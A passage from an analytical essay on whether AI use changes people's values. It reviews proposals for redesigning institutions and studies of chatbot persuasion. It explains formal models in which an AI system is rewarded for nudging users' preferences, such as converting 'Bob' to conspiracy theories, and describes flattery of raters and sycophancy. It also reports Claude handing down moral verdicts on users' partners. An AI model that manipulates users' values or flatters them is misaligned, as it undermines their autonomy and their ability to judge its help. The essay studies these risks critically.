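- workplaces, law and research
- education and support for people changing jobs

Some of these changes would restrain the people who use AI. In law, Weyl and colleagues want permanent records of government decisions made with AI, public legal models that citizens can use to contest those decisions, and legislatures with more analytical capacity of their own. Other changes would adapt institutions to the technology. Weyl and colleagues say companies should redesign themselves around what AI makes possible, replacing rigid hierarchies with temporary teams, as factories changed their layout to take advantage of small electric motors.

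The word "reverse" fits the second group better. Their own first historical example is the American reforms that followed rapid industrialisation, including antitrust enforcement, labor unions and independent regulators. Those reforms changed institutions a great deal, but they did so to check industrial power, and nobody would describe them as aligning citizens to the trusts. *Full Stack Alignment* has a less confusing picture. In *Full Stack Alignment*, a research plan, AI systems, markets and democracies all have to realign with what people find meaningful, so neither AI nor institutions set the standard for the other. (A philosophical paper, *The message hidden within the pattern*, uses the similar name "reverse alignment problem" for a danger, not a programme.)

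The historical evidence for the proposal is suggestive at best. Weyl and colleagues describe five cases, from the Progressive Era to Taiwan's digital democracy, chosen because institutions adjusted well. Cases chosen this way can't show how often redesign fails or whether it caused the success. Weyl and colleagues acknowledge that most "smart city" coalitions of the past decade struggled to deliver, and they treat one of the five cases, India's digital identity and payment system, as both a success and a warning. It gave hundreds of millions of people access to financial services, but failed identity checks deprived some of the poorest of food rations and pensions.

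Another argument for the programme is weaker. At the August discussion, Galen Hines-Pierce, one of its co-authors, claimed that institutions come to resemble their era's main tools for thinking, and RadicalxChange suggests that neural networks are therefore a guide to what to build next. But even if past institutions resembled their tools, that is no reason to make new ones resemble AI. Tim O'Reilly, another co-author, proposed paying creators by borrowing from backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each of a neural network's internal settings contributed to its error. Someone has to define the error before the procedure can start. A payment scheme based on it might measure how much a novel improved a model's test scores, but people would still have to decide whether test scores are a good basis for paying novelists.

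### Replies to the proposal

*reverse alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, is mostly favorable to the proposal. It accepts that bad institutions combined with well-aligned AI would probably make outcomes worse, but calls the plan difficult to get right because it concerns the building blocks of society. The post also compares reverse alignment to preparing the health sector for AI, since both create conditions that "optimize for deployers of AI". The comparison isn't meant as an attack, but conditions that suit a hospital deploying AI may not suit its nurses or patients.

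One commenter replied that aligning a model is not enough to align the whole system, because the applications built on it need aligning too. The maker of the legal assistant could, for example, have it tell users when their case is weak, which would be a narrower remedy than redesigning courts. Better applications would not replace institutional reform, though, because a user who wants to file a weak case can switch to a product that doesn't give this warning.

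A newsletter post in Chinese, *誰來稽核你的 Agent* ("Who audits your agent?"), objects that the plan omits auditing. This is somewhat too strong, since Weyl and colleagues want permanent records of government decisions. However, their section on AI agents relies on track records and reputation, and does not assign anyone to inspect the agents.

An earlier paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), raises the most serious difficulty. It argues that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to take part. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and that reason weakens if most of its revenue comes from AI companies. Redesigning an institution to run well with fewer people could therefore remove some of the pressure that made it serve people. This concern is inferred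 from incentives, not from a measured effect. Weyl and colleagues clearly want to give citizens more power, but their workplace proposals could weaken the bargaining position workers would need to win the protections proposed elsewhere in the plan.

### Who chooses for a group

For a group, the three-question test from earlier needs to cover who chooses the change, by what procedure, and whether the group can undo it, as well as what changes and by what standard. These additions are needed because a person who changes a habit usually lives with the result, whereas the people who redesign an institution may not.

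Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, describe a hypothetical public university that chooses to buy an AI tutoring system under a long-term contract. The vendor trains the system on the university's past student support data and keeps control of the preference data, safety principles, quality tests and future prices. The university can adjust only the system's standing instructions and who has access, so the vendor makes most of the choices after the contract is signed.

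The effects depend on how the university uses the AI tutor. If human tutors decide when to use it, it may support their work. If it replaces them, graduate students lose jobs and a chance to learn to teach, and the university may later have too few experienced tutors to return to human tutoring.

Sarkar and Faik are especially concerned with changes in what an institution counts as success. They suggest looking for aims that the makers of an AI system share with the institution adopting it. Universities, for example, compete for students and rankings as well as pursuing scholarship. A system built mainly for commercial success could lead a university to put more weight on competition, and the university might then justify adopting the system by its effect on recruitment. Sarkar and Faik expect this to happen less where teachers have firm authority over the curriculum, because commercial reasons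 carry less weight in academic decisions there. They offer this as a method of analysis and have not tested it on a real deployment.

A fair procedure also has to record what people think. RadicalxChange's *Reverse Alignment*, the notice for a follow-up event on democracy, describes software that drafts participants' responses for their approval, based on an interview or a prediction by their own AI agent. Approval is a safeguard, but a participant in a hurry may approve a view they would never have volunteered. Several groups at the August discussion had independently raised the problem of keeping an agent faithful to the person it represents. A persistent minority there also wanted ways of organising that don't depend on advanced computing.

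### An exam redesigned for AI

A school's history course might aim to teach students to weigh conflicting sources and build an argument from them. The school has always tested this with an essay written at home. Suppose 95 of its 100 students now hand in passing essays, many of them using AI, but only 55 could build such an argument alone.

A pass on the exam used to be decent evidence that a student could argue from sources. Now it mostly shows that the student can submit a good essay, so leaving the exam as it is would not preserve its aim. The school could again test whether students can argue from sources by setting a supervised essay on unfamiliar ones, which about 55 students would pass. If it instead let students use AI and marked only the finished text, about 95 would pass, which would look like success even though no student had become better at history.

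Weyl and colleagues recommend two kinds of assessment: one without electronic help, to verify basic skills, and one that tests what students can accomplish with AI that they could not do before. This seems sensible, since it protects the old aim and adds a new one openly. The recommendation leaves open how much each part should count. If the unaided part falls from half of the grade to a tenth over several years, the school may have replaced its aim without deciding to. Weyl and colleagues also expect that schools will need AI to run both kinds of assessment at scale. If an AI system does the marking, students will learn to write what it scores highly, and teachers would have to mark a sample themselves to check whether that is still good historical argument.

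Banning AI can also change the aim of an assignment. When a two-hour supervised essay replaces one written at home, it rewards speed and memory, and students lose the time to find sources, change their minds and rewrite. A school that cares about those abilities might keep the longer project and ask each student to defend it in conversation, though this would take a lot of teachers' time.

The aim may also deserve to change. Teachers, parents and students could decide that judging an AI-written argument matters more than composing one unaided. For that to be their choice, the school would have to tell them what the new exam no longer tests and let them object before it takes effect. The head teacher could also introduce the same exam to save on marking, or a default setting in software the school has bought could produce it, without anyone arguing for the change.

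To keep the change reversible, the school could give a small sample of students the old kind of task under supervision every year. It would also need to keep teachers who could mark the task and teach the skill. If scores fell, the school would see how much of the skill students were losing under the new exam. It could then restore the old exam for the next class, but students who had already left would have missed the teaching that came with it.

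## Evidence that AI use shifts opinions and values

Some researchers who write about two-way alignment assume that AI use affects people's values, much as a new exam changes what students practise and may, over time, change what they think is worth learning. A developer who wants AI to keep up with changing values needs to know whether this assumption is true, because the AI could be causing the changes it is supposed to follow.

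### What the reviews claim

In their 2024 review, Shen and colleagues write both that AI use "alters" people's values and that its impact on them "remains uncertain". Their introduction takes a middle position, referring to an evolution of human values "that may arise through our continued use of AI". Their evidence includes no measurement of a value shift, so it supports only the claim that the impact is uncertain.

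It is harder to tell whether they also recommend value change. One part of their research agenda is headed "Adapt humans and society to the latest AI advancements", but what they ask for under it, such as ways to learn from AI systems that surpass people, doesn't require anyone to change their values. They also want future work to "bolster a synergistic co-evolution between AI and human societies", however, and they expect human values to evolve as part of it. They therefore favour a process they expect to change values, without asking for any particular change.

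They also suggest that developers prepare by "forecasting human value evolution". Such a forecast can lead developers to make it come true. If a company predicts that people will care less about privacy and releases an assistant that records more, its users may get used to being recorded, and the prediction will look accurate. To notice this, someone would have to track users' values directly. In their 2026 workshop proposal, Shen and colleagues list trust, collective well-being and economic impact as examples of effects to measure, but not changes in what people value.

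*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* is a 2025 review by Jack McKinlay and colleagues of papers published up to November 2023. They examined the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 172 papers and analysed 85 in full. One person sorted the passages into themes. The reviewers conclude that people and AI agents "will adapt to each other", but warn that people may drift from "their own ideal values", so they propose value checks for people as well as machines.

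A person's own ideal values are the kind of standard that Shen and colleagues do not provide. This standard is still incomplete because McKinlay and colleagues do not say what a value check would involve, such as whether it would use a record of the person's earlier values.

The warning is also based more on argument than on measurement. McKinlay and colleagues cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor's concern about "moral deskilling", the possibility that long interaction with AI agents could harm people's morals. They also cite two papers on how hard it is to foresee AI's effects on values. By their description, none of these works measured such an effect.

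They discuss changing values at greater length under the name "value dynamism", but there they attribute the changes to causes other than AI, and the AI has to keep up with them. The context can change between one decision and the next, as when a care robot leaves a patient and meets a member of staff. A person's goals can change more slowly, as when a social media user who wanted entertainment begins to put mental health first. Societies change over years or centuries, as when men stopped fighting duels to defend their honour. The care robot example isn't a change of values in Schwartz's sense, since those values hold across situations. The social media example leaves out the possibility that the platform helped to form the user's original taste for entertainment.

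The review's passages on human-AI teams mostly cover how the AI learns from the people. McKinlay and colleagues found that researchers usually evaluate value alignment with simulations or theoretical proofs. Only two of the studies they surveyed had people assess a system's alignment by examining parts of it or working with it. This is little evidence for predicting how people will adapt.

McKinlay and colleagues point out that an AI agent in a team usually acts on behalf of some other person or group, which complicates any rule that the AI should always give way. A hospital's scheduling program, for instance, might refuse a doctor's request for a free weekend because the ward would be short of staff. The researchers want compromise in such conflicts and reject alignment in which one side's values absorb the other's. The doctor can work the weekend and still value time at home as much as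 before.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Researchers can test whether AI changes a person's opinions, judgements in a task or values, but evidence about one may reveal little about the others. Suppose a parent consults a chatbot about buying a tracking watch for a child. The parent's view on whether families should use such watches is an opinion. Whether a particular watch encrypts its data is a judgement that the facts can settle. The parent's values include how they rank safety against independence, in this decision and in many others over the following years. After reading about a data breach, the parent may turn against the watch without caring any less about safety.

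Participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle study often accepted a chatbot's wrong answers, but the puzzles measured judgements on a task, so these errors aren't evidence that what participants cared about had changed.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. Another 500 people then judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant affected both what participants wrote and their answers to a later survey about social media.

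The survey result matters more than the posts, because the assistant wrote some of the words in the posts. But people who have just written an argument may answer a survey consistently with it, or still have its points in mind. A survey taken right after the writing cannot show whether they would give the same answers a month later.

A 2024 follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, cited in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), reported that biased autocomplete suggestions also shifted attitudes on societal issues. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), summarizing earlier experiments, reports that paragraph-length suggestions may influence the opinions people express more than shorter ones do.

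Writing assistants also affect the text itself. The same summary includes experiments in which people wrote more positive reviews when the predictive text leaned positive, and in which Indian authors working with AI described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. An author may describe a festival more generically without feeling any differently about it.

Readers can't easily tell whether an AI assistant has changed a writer's opinions or only the text. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats distortion as a change in how other people perceive a writer and the writer's opinions, which could happen without any change in what the writer believes. This also makes it harder to track values through essays or social media posts, since a change in the posts might come from the assistant.

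Even a real change of opinion might be shallow. *When Stereotypes GTG* contrasts weakly held attitudes, which people adjust when they see new evidence, with implicit biases, which examples that contradict a stereotype can change briefly but rarely for good. The paper does not classify values in Schwartz's sense, meaning beliefs that guide a person's choices across many situations, but these are probably closer to implicit biases in how hard they are to change. If so, a shift in someone's view of social media after one writing session would be weak evidence of a change in their values.

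### Arguing with a chatbot

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured how far both the person and the chatbot changed position. The team, which included Hua Shen, who led the 2024 review, gave each of 266 US adults one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track children by GPS.

One group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web. The other two groups spent at least ten minutes arguing with GPT-4o, now an old model, which the researchers had instructed to take the opposite side. In one of these groups, the chatbot also had personal information about each participant, including their background, related opinions and initial argument. Participants rated their agreement with the proposal before and after. To find the chatbot's final position, the researchers prompted it to give its own rating in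 light of the conversation. The results below are on a five-point scale.

| | Read a statement | Standard chatbot | Personalised chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 83 | 84 | 82 |
| Average movement by the person | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Average movement by the chatbot | none | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| Gap between them before | number not given | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| Gap between them after | number not given | 1.71 | 1.65 |

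(The groups add up to 249 people, although the paper gives a total of 259.)

After adjusting for topic, people who argued with the standard chatbot moved 0.12 points more than people who read a statement, and those who argued with the personalised chatbot moved 0.18 points more. Neither difference was statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that human opinions "barely shifted" describes only the difference between the groups, since people who just read a statement moved by three-quarters of a point on average. Every group saw an opposing argument, so it is unclear how much of that movement was a response to the argument and how much was inconsistency in people's ratings.

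The measure also ignores direction. It counts a change from 4 to 3 after hearing a good objection the same as a change from 4 to 5 out of irritation. A chatbot that persuaded half its users and hardened the views of the other half could therefore get the same score as one that persuaded everybody.

The result also doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Based on the reported standard errors, the 95 percent range for the extra movement is about −0.2 to 0.5 points for either chatbot. Jakesch and colleagues had about six times as many participants, which may be why they detected a shift. Another possible reason is that people expect a debate opponent to try to persuade them, whereas a writing tool's suggestion becomes part of their own text. Neither experiment tested that explanation.

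People sometimes wavered during the debates and then returned to their original view. Jiang and colleagues used an AI model to label changes of stance at each turn, and found that both sides changed less often as the conversation went on. A rating taken halfway through might have shown more persuasion than the final one did, and a rating taken right after the conversation might likewise overstate what remains a week later. They did not follow participants up, but call for studies that last days or weeks.

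The chatbots changed much more than the people. The gap between the two sides fell by about half, and the chatbot did most of the moving in 90 of the 166 conversations, compared with 43 for the person. In seven of those 43, the person moved so far that the two swapped sides. Six of those seven people had the personalised chatbot, so personalisation may make a chatbot more persuasive, but the number of cases is very small.

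Participants underestimated how far the chatbots had moved towards their views. With the standard chatbot, the gap between its position and theirs narrowed by about 44 percent of the scale's length, but by participants' own ratings it narrowed by only about 29 percent. Jiang and colleagues worry that people who don't realise a chatbot has changed its position will take its agreement as a sign that they were right. Long use could then strengthen opinions people already had. A study that measured only whether people switched sides would miss that influence.

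### Asking a chatbot what is right

The researchers in these experiments gave the AI an opinion to defend, whereas in everyday use people often ask for its opinion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic at the time.

They looked for signs of "situational disempowerment", which they define as the extent to which a person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are "inauthentic to their values", or their actions conflict with those values. They take their idea of values from Schwartz. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The person knows the facts and thinks the forest matters, but a conversation with an AI pressures them, without their noticing, into putting economic needs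 first. Pressure in the other direction would also count.

A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, they measured how far a person hands moral decisions to the AI. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. The frequencies in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

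| Potential for distorted value judgements | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks the AI to decide what is right or wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |

The moderate and severe cases came to 7,883 conversations, or about one in 190. Many were about people in the user's life. Users asked whether they had been in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude judged someone's character, using words such as "toxic", instead of helping users work out what they valued. Users rarely objected. When Sharma and colleagues combined the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions, they found moderate or severe potential in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships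 and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those on software development.

These rates are approximate, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. The AI rater came within one level of a human's rating more than 95 percent of the time, but this is a loose test because the scale has only four levels, including "none". If the AI rated a severe case as moderate, that still counted as a success.

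More importantly, asking for a moral verdict need not distort a person's value judgements. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a patient relying on a doctor's judgement, which does no harm if the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest. Someone who asks Claude whether a friend's lie was serious may get an answer that fits their own values well, or may ignore it. The table therefore shows how often people gave Claude a chance to influence their value judgements, not how often it did so.

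Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user saying they regretted following the advice. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, for actions in 0.018 percent, and for value judgements in none. They caution that distorted value judgements may still have occurred, because a user would have had to recognise the problem and mention it in the same conversation.

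Another difficulty is that the method, which is suited to finding people who acted against their values, would tend to miss people whose values have changed, because they may have nothing to regret. Suppose the person in the forest example comes to believe sincerely that economic needs come first, and still believes it years later. Their judgement about the forest now fits their values again, so nothing in their messages would reveal a conflict. By the study's definition, the judgement would no longer clearly be inauthentic unless someone compared it with their earlier values.

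### How people rate these conversations

To find out whether people like such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements received a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did those with potential for distorted beliefs or actions.

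The pattern reversed when there were signs that a user's value judgement or action had actually been distorted, with those conversations receiving a smaller share of thumbs up than average. This is less informative than it looks, because the signs often included regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

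The higher ratings for conversations with mere potential are harder to dismiss, but they are also limited evidence. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and there is no way to know how the same users would have rated a reply that asked what mattered to them. Some may have wanted a direct answer.

Developers might still train a model on such ratings and so encourage it to give verdicts. Sharma and colleagues tested one step of this process using a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. This selection did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies, so that preference model did not encourage dependence but did little to prevent it.

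Moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations over the year. People may have been relying on Claude more for personal judgements, or different people may have been giving ratings, or fewer may have been complaining about basic errors as the models improved. Because the researchers did not follow individual users, the trend can't show that anyone came to rely on Claude more, let alone that their values changed.

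### What a test of value change would need

None of these studies measured a lasting change in values as Schwartz defines them. The experiments covered one issue on one occasion, and the Claude study examined conversations one at a time. They therefore leave open whether a year of daily use changes what people value. A small effect in a ten-minute debate is poor evidence either that a year of use would do nothing or that small effects would add up.

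Schwartz's ratings of guiding principles, from −1 to 7, could be used to find out whether AI use shifts people's values. Suppose a group of people rate independence at 5.5 and security at 5.0 before they start using an AI assistant for personal decisions. A year later, they rate independence at 5.0 and security at 5.5. Independence has fallen by 1 point relative to security.

Some of that swing might have happened anyway. People's priorities also change when they have children, lose a job or live through a recession. The researchers would need a similar group without the assistant, and ideally would decide at random who got it. If independence lost 0.2 points relative to security in the comparison group, the best estimate of the assistant's effect would be:

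1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 points

To learn whether the change lasted, the researchers would have to ask again after participants had gone some time without the assistant. They would also need to look at choices unrelated to AI, such as which job offer someone accepted, because a value should guide behaviour in many situations. Participants would have to fill in the questionnaire without the assistant's help.

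Averages could still hide changes in individuals. If the assistant led half of its users to care more about independence and the other half to care more about security, the two changes might cancel out and leave the group average unchanged. Researchers would have to report how far each person moved and in which direction. A study of this kind would need user interviews, analysis of several sessions and randomised trials, all of which Anthropic names as useful next steps.

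## How a system can reach agreement by changing the person

Even without such studies, researchers can work out which designs would tend to change people's values, whether or not the developer intends it. A training method can accidentally reward a system for changing people, an assistant can hold its user to values they are leaving behind, and a product can offer people a simplified version of their values that they come to accept.

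### A reward for changing the person

Developers usually train AI systems to maximise a reward, a number that represents how good an outcome is for people. The standard mathematics assumes that people judge the same outcome the same way throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their "dynamic reward Markov decision process" consists of:

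- the situations that can arise
- the states of mind the person can be in, each written θ
- the actions the AI can take
- the probability of each next situation and next θ, given the current ones and the AI's action
- a separate reward function for each θ

A person's state of mind, θ, includes anything that affects how they judge an action, such as preferences, beliefs or emotions, so it covers more than values in Schwartz's sense. The AI's actions can change θ, and the same action can have different rewards under different states of mind.

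In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each later exposure at +100. A system that adds up these values has a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so it will convert Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead.

The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, while the converted Bob would always want to see it. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this "normatively ambiguous", meaning that no course of action is best by every set of values the person could come to have. The numbers are not enough to decide which Bob to listen to, because they could equally describe a child who hates the first swimming lesson and loves all the later ones.

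### Ten steps of delegation

Much smaller changes can also pay. Suppose a person values doing their own work at 10 points a step and having an assistant do it at 4. The assistant can spend one step nudging them to delegate, perhaps by interrupting with warnings about how long the work will take. That step is worth −3 to the person, both at the time and in hindsight. Afterwards they value delegating at 12 and still value their own work at 10. Over ten steps, the totals are:

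no nudge: 10 × 10 = 100

nudge, scored by the person's values at each step: −3 + 9 × 12 = 105

nudge, scored by the person's final values: −3 + 9 × 12 = 105

nudge, scored by the person's initial values: −3 + 9 × 4 = 33

An assistant that maximises either of the 105-point scores will nudge the person to delegate, although nobody told it to increase delegation and the person initially preferred to do the work. By the end, the person is content and the assistant is giving them what they want. They agree because the person's values changed, as with the user who gradually stopped minding being recorded.

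Scoring by current values and scoring by final values give the same total here, but the totals can differ when the nudge comes later. Suppose the assistant takes over the work for nine steps against the person's wishes and nudges them only in the tenth. By the person's values at each step, this is worth 9 × 4 − 3 = 33. By their final values, it is worth 105, because each of the nine unwelcome steps now counts as 12. A system scored by final values can ignore people's objections as long as it changes their values before the end.

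Carroll and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, so the chatbot can earn better ratings by flattering them or hiding information from them. The researchers also compare recommender systems that collect clicks over time to scoring by current values. Both comparisons simplify, and they describe what the training rewards rather than what any particular product has learned to do.

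The nudge's effect also has to last long enough to raise the total. Over seven steps, nudging the person brings 69 points and leaving them alone brings 70. Over eight steps, the totals are 81 and 80. A developer could therefore remove this incentive by having the assistant plan no more than seven steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two states of mind and a one-way change between them. If the changed person yields a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged person ever could, a system scored by current values will bring about the change once it plans far enough ahead.

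Shortening a system's planning horizon only partly solves the problem, because some influence on users increases the system's reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click now, but the user loses trust later, and a system with a short planning horizon doesn't account for that loss. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

The 10 points before the nudge and the 12 after it arguably come, in effect, from different judges. The nudge may have made the person a more generous rater without making them any happier, which is a good reason to doubt that they are better off. But a system that learns from ratings still has an incentive to nudge, because it will pursue the higher rating whatever caused it.

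### Holding people to the values they began with

Scoring by initial values would guard against the nudge, which gets 33 points against 100, but it would also block welcome learning. With the same numbers, a listener might value familiar songs at 10 and jazz at 4. One tedious lesson on how to follow an improvisation, worth −3, would raise the value of jazz to 12. An assistant that scores by initial values would never suggest the lesson, even if the listener would have been grateful for it for life.

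The harm can be more serious than missing out on jazz. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences. If the user initially approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

They call the general problem "lock-in". If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when developers recorded his preferences, the system would work to keep him one, and would convert him back if he changed his mind. Retraining it on fresh preferences might not help, because Bob would repeat the old ones. This is awkward for the two-way framework, which aims to fix static alignment by keeping AI up to date with people's values. An update can't pick up a change in values that the system has already prevented.

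Less obviously, a system that follows someone's initial values can drive them away from those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that scores outcomes by this ambition encourages him to pursue it. Once he is a poet he hates it, scoring each step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

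### Eight ways of keeping score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The third column below applies each of them to the ten-step example.

| Objective | Whose values score a step | Does the assistant nudge? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Yes, 105 to 100 | Rewards moving people to values that are easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person's at the end | Yes, 105 to 100 | Ignores earlier objections |
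| Initial | The person's at the start | No, 33 to 100 | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had by then without the AI | No, 33 to 100 | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | No, the rule forbids it | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | No, −3 to 10 | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
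| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | No, but it takes over the work at once if the later values are chosen | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | No, the initial values veto it | Often permits only inaction |

The last of these is their own proposal. They call a plan "unambiguously desirable" if the person would rate it at least as highly as being left alone in every state of mind they could reach. From the plans that pass, the system picks one that can't be made better under one set of values without making it worse under another. In the example, the nudge fails because the person's initial values rank it far below being left alone.

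The jazz lesson fails for the same reason. A touch typing lesson could pass if the person already valued fast typing at 12 per step before they could do it. The total would then be 105 under both the old and new values. ParetoUD therefore allows help that people would endorse both before and after receiving it, usually better ways to reach goals they already have. It is much less likely to allow help that gives them a new goal.

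Each of the eight objectives either rewards unwanted influence in some setting or is so restrictive that the system's best option is often to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off between restricting a system to help that no version of the person would reject and deciding for themselves which influence is acceptable, at the risk of being wrong.

The evidence for this is a set of small invented cases, which can prove that an objective sometimes fails but not how often it would fail in a real product. The model also assumes that the system knows what people want and how their wants will change, which no developer does. Carroll and colleagues reply that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. That seems right about the choice of objective, but it leaves open whether an ordinary assistant could discover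 a nudge that its objective rewards. They are also cautiously hopeful, since people manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose preferences change.

### An assistant that lives in the past

An assistant that is influential and out of date can also affect someone's values, even if it gains nothing by doing so. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) studied this possibility by simulating a society in which everyone has a personal assistant.

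Each simulated person has a list of 60 numbers, V, that represents their values. The assistant keeps its own estimate of them, M. A third list, E, represents the values that would serve the person best in current social conditions. At every step, both the estimate and the person change:

new M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

new V = V + α × (M − V) + w × (E − V) + pull from friends + random exploration

The speed of personalisation, λ, is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. The AI's influence, α, is how strongly the person drifts towards what the assistant believes about them. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", reasoning that people trust an assistant more when it acts consistently on their values. The parameter w is how fast people learn from their circumstances. By default, α and λ are both 0.1 and w is 0.05.

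For example, a new parent used to give family time a weight of 0.2 and now gives it 0.6, though 0.8 would suit their new life best. The assistant still uses the estimate of 0.2, which was once correct, so it keeps filling the parent's evenings with work. If we ignore friends and random exploration, the assistant changes the parent's weight by 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.04, and experience changes it by 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.6) = +0.01. The weight falls to 0.57, back towards the value the parent used to hold.

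The assistant's estimate rises to 0.24 in the same step, so the pull weakens as it catches up. If conditions keep changing, however, it never catches up completely. For one person and a steady change in one direction, Tomašev and colleagues derive how far everyone falls behind:

person's lag behind conditions = (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w) steps

assistant's lag behind the person = 1 ÷ λ steps

The table applies these formulas with w at its default.

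| AI influence (α) | Speed of personalisation (λ) | Person's lag | Assistant's lag behind the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps | 2 steps |

With personalisation at 0.1, the assistant matches the person equally well whether the person is 20 steps behind or 120. A company that measured only this match would see no sign of a problem. Users in the model miss it too, because they use the assistant less when its estimate differs from their values, but not when both have drifted away from what would serve them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". It is harder to escape if the assistant is sycophantic, because flattery hides any mismatch that remains.

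They also tested a sudden, extreme change in conditions. A population with α at 0.1 soon recovered. A population with α at 0.5 was still badly adapted and using its assistants heavily when the run ended, 120 steps after the change. They describe this population as trapped, which is too strong for a single shock, because they prove that their basic model always settles. At the default settings, their equations imply that the remaining gap eventually halves about every 14 steps without AI influence, every 31 steps with α at 0.1 and every 89 steps with α at 0.5. The α = 0.5 population was recovering very slowly, and the run stopped early in its recovery.

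Faster personalisation helps a good deal. Recovery took much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1, and raising λ removed most of the delay. But this conflicts with the lesson of the ten-step example. An assistant that immediately adopted its user's latest values would hardly hold the new parent back, but it would also accept without question an enthusiasm for delegating that it had produced itself. The simulation can't show this drawback because its assistants gain no reward from changing anyone.

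Tomašev and colleagues also suggest reducing the assistant's influence while a person is adapting. The assistant's estimate of the person's values must update faster too. Otherwise, the assistant will pull the person back toward the old estimate once its influence returns. Both adjustments require knowing how far the person's values are from the ones that would serve them best. A real assistant would have to guess what someone ought to value, which is the problem developers hoped to avoid by learning values from users.

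### When the developer's values are in the mix

Two extensions of the model make the effects larger. In one, social conditions partly follow what people value, as laws follow public opinion. When people change slowly, their institutions do too, which gives people less reason to change. If institutions respond at a rate of 0.05 and the other settings stay at their defaults, then without AI influence, conditions change at half the speed that outside events alone would produce. This falls to a third of that speed when α is 0.1 and a seventh when α is 0.5.

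The other extension gives every assistant a fixed set of values chosen by its developer, such as a written constitution, which pulls the assistant's estimate of the user toward those values. People then stay permanently away from the values that suit their own circumstances, instead of just lagging behind them. If the strength of this pull, α and λ are all 0.1, and we ignore the influence of friends, each person settles halfway between the values that suit their circumstances and the developer's values. This is the closest the paper comes to literally aligning humans to AI. It also makes different communities more alike, even if their members never meet.

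The weight these results deserve depends mainly on α. The simulation assumes, without testing, that assistants pull people's values towards their own estimates. In support, Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI changed people's opinions or weakened their belief in conspiracy theories, but these opinions and beliefs are not values in Schwartz's sense. An assistant that asked the new parent what had changed might even speed up the adjustment, which would make α negative.

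The model's standard is also questionable. It defines the right values as those that fit current conditions, so any delay in adopting them counts as a loss. If a society began to tolerate the persecution of a minority, a citizen who kept the older values would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and add that being anchored to the past could sometimes protect people. The model therefore supports a narrower conclusion than theirs: an assistant with a long memory can delay a change in its user's values, whether that change is good or bad.

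### Values that are easier to measure

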